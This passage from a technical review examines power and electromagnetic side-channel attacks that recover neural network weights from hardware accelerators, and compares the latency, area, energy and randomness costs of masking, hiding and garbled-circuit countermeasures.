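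A close-range electromagnetic probe makes balancing even less effective. A measurement on the supply line adds up the current of both wires, but a probe just above the chip may be nearer to one wire and pick up its field more strongly. The designer then has to balance the wires' fields at every position where an attacker could place a probe, as well as their total current.

A chip can also keep its power use steadier without redesigned gates. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier "active fence" for encryption hardware, which turns ring oscillators on and off according to a voltage sensor. It increased the number of traces CPA needs 167-fold, to about 300,000, but doubled the FPGA area and used 50% more power. By the formula above, making the noise about 13 times stronger would increase the number of traces by the same factor.

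### When other multiplications act as noise

Many accelerators already produce noise without any countermeasure, because dozens of MAC units run at once. If n units process independent inputs and their signals are equally strong, one unit's correlation with the total power is

ρ = 1/√n

and the attack takes n times as many traces as with one unit. With 64 units, 1,000 traces become 64,000. The attacker can often avoid this by setting the other units' inputs to zero, so that their registers stop switching.

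This trick fails if all the units receive the same input, as they do when an accelerator computes several neurons of a layer together. Manuel Brosch and three co-authors studied this case in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*. Each of their units multiplied the shared input by a different 8-bit weight and added the product to its own 32-bit running sum.

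Since every unit responds to the same input, their power signals tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of units has an average correlation of r, one unit's correlation with the total is

ρ = √( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

As n grows, ρ falls towards √r instead of zero. In Brosch's noise-free simulations, it levelled off at about 0.4 when the attack targeted the eighth multiplication, which would correspond to an r of about 0.16. The attack still failed with about 15 units or more, because some wrong weights matched the total better than the right one. Collecting more traces eventually reveals the right weight when the noise is independent, but here it would only make the attacker more confident in a wrong one.

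For example, suppose two units hold the weights 3 and 5, both receive the inputs 1, 3, 5, 9, 11 and 13 in turn, and the chip leaks the number of 1 bits in each product. The readings, summed over the two units, are 4, 6, 7, 8, 7 and 6.

| Guess | Correlation with the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.58 |
| 3 and 5 together | 1.00 |
| 5 and 7 together (next-best pair) | 0.81 |

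CPA on single weights finds 5, but then ranks 7 above 3, although neither unit holds 7. Repeating the same inputs would not change the ranking.

On an FPGA running at 1 MHz, the attack already failed with eight units, using 100,000 traces. With a single unit, about 20,000 traces had been enough, although the correlation was only slightly higher for the right pair of weights (0.79) than for the best wrong pair (0.77). Brosch and colleagues attribute the lower limit on the real chip to noise. But independent noise reduces the correlation of every guess by the same factor, so it can't keep a wrong guess ahead once there are enough traces. Between eight and 15 units, the attack might have worked with more traces, unless other input-dependent activity was interfering. Loading the next input, for instance, had obscured the first multiplication in their traces.

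They conclude that designs with 15 or more units on one input don't need masking if whole-chip power measurement is the only threat. This holds for the attack they tested, CPA on one unit at a time. The measurement can still contain information about the weights, as the last two rows of the table show.

An attacker might not need to test all 2⁶⁴ combinations of eight 8-bit weights. Because the total is a sum over the units, they could average the readings for each of the 256 possible inputs and solve the resulting equations for the number of units that hold each weight. They would need a second multiplication to distinguish weights with identical predictions, such as 1, 2 and 4. This idea is untested and requires an accurate leakage model for every unit.

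### Breaking an array one column at a time

Li and colleagues had already shown that whole-chip power can be enough for power analysis. They built two systolic arrays with 8-bit weights on an FPGA, one with a single column of three units and one with three such columns. In both, the weights stay in place, the inputs move from left to right, and the partial sums move down.

Ordinary CPA recovered all three weights of the single column with 20,000 traces. In the larger array, it recovered the weights of only the rightmost of three columns, even with 460,000 traces. It also failed on the other two in a noise-free simulation, so measurement noise wasn't the cause. Units in neighbouring columns responded to the same input in the same cycle, and the power signals of one such pair had a correlation of 0.29. This array resisted ordinary CPA with three columns, so the limits of eight and 15 units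 don't apply to every design.

The team then used an identical device whose weights they could choose:

1. They recovered the rightmost column with ordinary CPA. It is the easiest target because the inputs stop there.
2. They loaded those weights into the second device, set all its other weights to zero, and recorded its power for every input in the original set.
3. They subtracted these recordings from the original traces, which removed the rightmost column's contribution, and attacked the middle column.
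4. They repeated the process with both known columns loaded, and recovered the last one.

The attack recovered all nine weights with 40,000 of the 60,000 traces recorded from the target. The team also recorded 120,000 traces from the second device. The attack mainly requires a first column that ordinary CPA can break, and a large unit that sends one input to every multiplier at once may not have one. The attack therefore disproves the general claim that shared inputs hide weights from whole-chip measurement, but it doesn't prove that every large accelerator is vulnerable.

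*Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization* (2025) reports that processing several channels of a convolution in parallel reduced an attack's success rate to below 4.5% on the image classifiers VGG-16 and MobileNet. On the much smaller LeNet-5, the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time.

Local probes remove much of the protection because they pick up signals from only part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues did not test such attacks, but estimated that a probe would have to isolate no more than 15 units in theory, and four or fewer on their FPGA. The *BarraCUDA* attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards shows that close-range measurement can work on a far more parallel chip. The attackers positioned a probe precisely near the GPU core and recorded about 15 million traces, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

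## Comparing the costs in latency, area and energy

The noise from parallel multiplications requires no extra time, circuit area or energy, but every deliberate countermeasure adds to at least one of them. The table below gives each protected design's time, area and energy as multiples of those of its unprotected version, so 1.03 means 3% more. A network written as 784–1,024×3–10 has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs.

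The table includes one recent hiding design, from *Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026). It protects a chip that multiplies binary weights and inputs inside its memory and counts the 1s among the products. The circuit sends the products to the counter in random order, eight at a time. The counter moves up or down by one at every step, even when the product is 0, and uses Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in a single bit.

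| Design | Network | Platform | Time | Area or memory | Energy or power | Traces and order tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 784–1,024×3–10, binary | FPGA | 2.27 | LUTs 2.73, flip-flops 1.78 | – | First-order leak at 40,000; second-order attack succeeded at 3,700 |
| BoMaNet, ripple-carry | 784–1,010×3–10, binary | FPGA | 1.03 | LUTs 5.4, flip-flops 6.8 | – | No first-order leak in 2 million |
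| BoMaNet, Kogge-Stone, shuffled | 784–1,023×3–10, binary | FPGA | 1.03 | LUTs 4.7, flip-flops 6.6 | – | No first-order leak in 2 million |
| ModuloNET | 784–1,024×3–10, binary | FPGA | 1.00 | LUTs 3.1, flip-flops 4.5 | – | No first-order leak in 2 million (smaller network) |
| ModuloNET, convolutional | Small, binary | FPGA | 1.01 | LUTs 1.9, flip-flops 4.1 | – | No first-order leak in 1 million |
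| RISC-V co-design | 64–64×2–10, binary | FPGA | 2.03 | Same circuit in both modes | – | No first-order leak in 2 million |
| Masked C library | 784–1,000–10, multi-bit | Desktop processor | 5.5 | Memory 2 | – | No first-order leak in 1 million (tiny network, microcontroller) |
| Threshold-implementation chip | 50 multi-bit MACs | 28 nm chip | 1.4 | Chip area 1.64 | Energy 5.5 | No first-order leak in 2 million |
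| Gray-code counter | Binary | 40 nm design, tested on FPGA | 1.00 | Area 1.37 | Power 1.51 | First-order attack failed with 1 million |
| BlackJack | Seven models | 65 nm design | 1.006 | Area 1.02 | Power 1.03 | First-order attack failed with 1,000 |
| MACPruning | MobileNetV2 | Microcontroller | 1.006 | – | – | First-order attack succeeded with 50,000 (smaller layer) |

The BoMaNet and co-design entries leave out the leakage from loading the pixels.

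The designs with the lowest overheads all use hiding, and the evidence for them is weaker. Mir and colleagues tested theirs with a million traces, but they overestimate the benefit of the random order. They calculate a probability of (1/8)¹⁶ that a whole pattern repeats, and conclude that the number of traces an attack needs is the inverse square of that probability. But each product has only eight possible positions, so by the n² rule an attack needs 64 times as many traces. The count after every eighth step is also the same for any order, so an attacker could target those moments, when only the counter's steady switching protects the weights.

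Few papers measure energy. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues list higher latency and a "moderate power overhead" for masking, but give no figures and do not mention area. In the table, however, several masked designs are almost as fast as the unmasked versions but several times larger, and the only masked design with an energy figure uses 5.5 times as much energy.

### Why the multipliers don't rank the designs

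MaskedNet and BoMaNet have different unprotected baselines, which complicates the apparent finding that MaskedNet needs much less area and BoMaNet is much faster. MaskedNet's baseline adds up a whole neuron in parallel, while BoMaNet's does everything with one adder. Dubey and colleagues compare them using the area-delay product, which multiplies the number of LUTs and flip-flops by the number of clock cycles. The parallel baseline is 13 times as large but takes about 890 times fewer cycles, so its product is 68 times lower.

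Dividing each masked design's product by that of its own baseline removes this difference:

| Design | Unprotected product (billions) | Masked product (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 0.125 | 0.644 | 5.2 |
| BoMaNet, ripple-carry | 8.43 | 51.5 | 6.1 |
| BoMaNet, Kogge-Stone, shuffled | 8.43 | 47.7 | 5.7 |
| ModuloNET | 8.62 | 31.0 | 3.6 |
| ModuloNET, convolutional | 0.76 | 1.89 | 2.5 |

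MaskedNet and BoMaNet have similar overheads, although BoMaNet withstood far more traces. The product for the masked ripple-carry BoMaNet is 80 times worse than for the masked MaskedNet, but most of that gap comes from the baselines. Dubey and colleagues report the factor of 80 for the Kogge-Stone version, but their figures give 74 for that version.

MaskedNet's combined count of LUTs and flip-flops grows by a factor of 2.28, which matches the 2.3 in its abstract. The abstract may therefore have only its latency figure wrong, rather than two numbers swapped as suggested earlier.

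The product is still a crude measure because it gives a LUT the same weight as a flip-flop and ignores memory blocks, clock speed and energy.

A design can also keep its increase in latency small by using much more area. Without the buffers that keep its adder busy, the ripple-carry BoMaNet would be only about 2.4 times as large as its baseline, but roughly 101 times slower. The 101-fold latency in Maji's comparison comes from this unbuffered case. Maji's own latency figure of 1.4 covers only 50 MACs and may not hold for a whole network.

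Mir and colleagues report up to 12.7 times less area overhead than earlier work, but they seem to have treated the earlier design's total area ratio as its overhead. Their own overhead is 37%, and 12.7 × 37% is 470%, which matches the factor of 4.7 for the Kogge-Stone BoMaNet. A design 4.7 times as large as its baseline has an overhead of 370%, which would make the improvement tenfold. The baselines also differ, so even the corrected figure is weak evidence of which method needs less area.

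### Scaling the designs to one network

In their co-design paper, Dubey and colleagues estimated how long several masked designs would take to run the same network, with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs. It has

784 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 406,528

multiplications. They assumed that each design's running time grows in proportion to this number.

| Design | Estimated clock cycles |
|---|---|
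| Threshold-implementation chip | 400,000 |
| ModuloNET | 410,000 |
| BoMaNet | 420,000 |
| RISC-V co-design | 467,000 |
| Masked C library | 19,680,000 |

Masked hardware needs about 4 × 10⁵ cycles and masked software about 2 × 10⁷. The hardware figures are close together largely because every design is assumed to handle one multiplication per cycle. Dubey and colleagues had no latency figure for the 28 nm chip, so they used the number of multiplications as its cycle count, although the chip can process eight at a time.

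The proportional scaling also favours BoMaNet by underestimating its cycle count. Its ripple-carry adder processes neurons in rounds of 101, so 512 neurons take five full rounds and a sixth round with only seven neurons. Including the wasted time in the output layer, the total is about 527,000 cycles, a quarter more than the estimate.

The gap between hardware and software is harder to interpret. The software multiplies multi-bit numbers and splits the weights into shares, while three of the four hardware designs use binary weights and do not split them. The software figure probably comes from a desktop processor, although Dubey and colleagues describe it as a microcontroller result. It is 48 cycles per weight, the same as Athanasiou and colleagues measured on a desktop for a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. Their microcontroller had too little memory even for a much smaller network.

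If the software runs on a 3 GHz desktop processor, it may take less time than the co-design. Its 20 million cycles would take about 7 milliseconds, while the co-design would take 47 milliseconds at the 10 MHz used in its tests. The desktop processor would probably use far more energy, but neither paper compares the two on energy. For the 28 nm chip, Maji's energy figures work out at 0.85 microjoules for this network without protection and 4.7 microjoules with it.

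### Where the area goes

Dubey and colleagues break down the logic of two versions of BoMaNet by block. The percentages below are shares of the sum of the listed blocks, which is about 3% more than the reported totals.

| Block | Ripple-carry LUTs | Share | Kogge-Stone LUTs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers that keep the adder busy | 5,486 | 54% | 1,792 | 20% |
| Random number generators | 1,188 | 12% | 3,112 | 34% |
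| Masked adder | 929 | 9% | 1,572 | 17% |
| Output layer | 54 | 1% | 50 | 1% |
| Controller | 1,471 | 15% | 1,513 | 17% |
| Logic for stored weights | 1,009 | 10% | 1,027 | 11% |

With the faster adder, the random number generators become the largest block. They also take up 41% of the flip-flops, compared with 18% in the ripple-carry version. A more compact source of random bits would therefore save more area than a smaller adder.

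The controller and weight storage are needed with or without masking. In a design with a single adder, they make up most of the unprotected circuit, which keeps the overhead ratio low. The same effect lowers the ratio for the convolutional ModuloNET.

### How many random bits a layer needs

The number of random bits depends mainly on whether the chip can reuse a mask for several neurons. If it draws one k-bit mask for each of n inputs and uses it for the whole layer, it needs

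n × k bits

If it draws a new mask for every multiplication in a layer of m neurons, it needs

n × m × k bits

The table applies these formulas to a first layer with 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons. For Boolean masking, k is the number of random bits the masked adder uses per addition.

| Method | k | Random bits per inference |
|---|---|---|
| One mask per pixel, as in MaskedNet | 8 | 6,272 |
| One mask per pixel, with ModuloNET's number size | 15 | 11,760 |
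| New mask for every multiplication, as in ModuloNET | 15 | 12 million |
| New mask for every weight, as in the C library without reuse | 32 | 26 million |
| Boolean masking, ripple-carry adder | 60 | 48 million |
| Boolean masking, Kogge-Stone adder | about 160 | 128 million |

Doubling both the inputs and the neurons doubles the first two figures and quadruples the others. Reusing a pixel's mask for many neurons doesn't weaken first-order protection, because each share is still random, but it does help a second-order attacker.

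In a sequential design, a larger layer takes longer but needs no more random bits per cycle. BoMaNet's generators use Trivium, a cipher that can produce 2⁶⁴ bits before it needs a new key. At 73 bits per cycle and 24 MHz, producing that many bits would take more than 300 years.

A parallel design needs many more random bits per cycle than a serial one. BoMaNet's generators take about 16 LUTs for each random bit they produce per cycle. If MaskedNet drew new masks for all 784 pixels at every cycle, it would need 6,272 bits per cycle. At that rate, its generators would take about 100,000 LUTs, nearly twice as many as the whole masked design.

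More shares also require more randomness. A domain-oriented masked AND needs one random bit with two shares but three with three shares.

### Garbled circuits

*HWGN2* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses garbled circuits to protect neural networks against power analysis. Masking splits each value into shares within one device, whereas a garbled circuit divides the work between two parties, here the network's owner and the device in the attacker's hands.

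The owner's computer gives every wire in a circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels. The device has only one label for each input, so it can decrypt only one output label, and it can't determine whether that label means 0 or 1. The device gets the labels for the user's own input through oblivious transfer, an exchange that gives it the label for each bit without revealing the bit to the owner. The labels are new for every inference, so the device's power consumption should depend on random numbers, not on the weights.

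HWGN2 also hides the network's architecture by applying this to the instructions of a small processor. The table gives its costs for a 784–1,024×3–10 network at 20 MHz.

| Design | LUTs | Flip-flops | Exchanges | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected processor | 1,773 | 1,255 | – | – | – |
| HWGN2, one instruction at a time | 1,775 | 1,278 | 2,346 | 3.25 s | 12.39 MB |
| HWGN2, all instructions at once | 94,701 | 52,534 | 2 | 0.68 s | 619 MB |

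The smaller version of HWGN2 adds almost nothing to the processor and uses less than a third of ModuloNET's LUTs. But ModuloNET would run a network of the same size in about 0.15 seconds at 20 MHz, which is 22 times faster than the smaller version and nearly five times faster than the larger one. HWGN2 also needs a second computer, a desktop PC in these tests, and its times exclude preparing the garbled instructions in advance.

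The reported 12.39 MB looks too low for a network with 2.9 million weights. It amounts to about 4 bytes per weight, while one garbled AND gate usually takes at least 32 bytes. Adding up n binary products takes about n such gates, so the network should need at least 93 MB. Hashemi and colleagues count only 9,380 gates in their circuit, so the circuit must run many times during an inference. The reported figure may not include new garbled data for each run.

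HWGN2 still has far lower overhead than early systems for computing on encrypted or secret-shared data. Dubey and colleagues cite overheads of 30,000 times for CryptoNets and 500 times for SecureML, though a later system, XONN, reduced the overhead to 13 times. HWGN2's main drawback for a device sold to customers is that it needs fresh data from the owner for every inference. An owner who can provide that data could often run the network on their own server instead, unless users want to keep their inputs private.

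### What happens in larger networks

Dubey and colleagues built versions of ModuloNET with up to about 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer. The number of LUTs and flip-flops grew linearly with the number of neurons. For M neurons in each of three hidden layers, the running time in cycles is roughly

785M + 2M(M + 1) + 10(M + 1)

Going from 1,024 to 4,096 neurons raises the protected version's latency from 2.9 million to 36.8 million cycles, or about 1.5 seconds at 24 MHz. The unprotected version slows down just as much, so the ratio of protected to unprotected latency stays near 1. The design runs out of on-chip memory for the weights before it runs out of logic.

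A practical accelerator for a large network would use many adders or multipliers, so the published ratios may not predict its overhead well. In the co-design paper, Dubey and colleagues expect the overhead to grow linearly with the number of processing units, but call for more research to measure it. The ratio could rise or fall, depending on the masking method. In BoMaNet, each additional Kogge-Stone adder, with its own buffers and random number generators, would take about 6,500 LUTs, compared with around 20 for an ordinary 20-bit adder. With 64 adders, the masked design could be roughly a hundred times as large as the unprotected one, instead of 4.7 times.

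ModuloNET should scale much better in its first layer, where many units could share the same masked pixel and each would need only a second ordinary adder. Its hidden layers scale less well because the design converts each weighted activation to arithmetic shares separately. Some large accelerators might not need added countermeasures if the noise from their own parallel units protects them enough.

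The FPGA designs also keep all their weights on the chip, so their overheads don't include protecting external memory. For a network with a billion 8-bit weights, splitting each weight into two shares would increase storage from 1 GB to 2 GB. To refresh every share at each inference, the chip would need eight billion random bits and would have to write all 2 GB back to memory. A language model reads its weights again for every token it generates, so it would have to repeat the refresh for each token.
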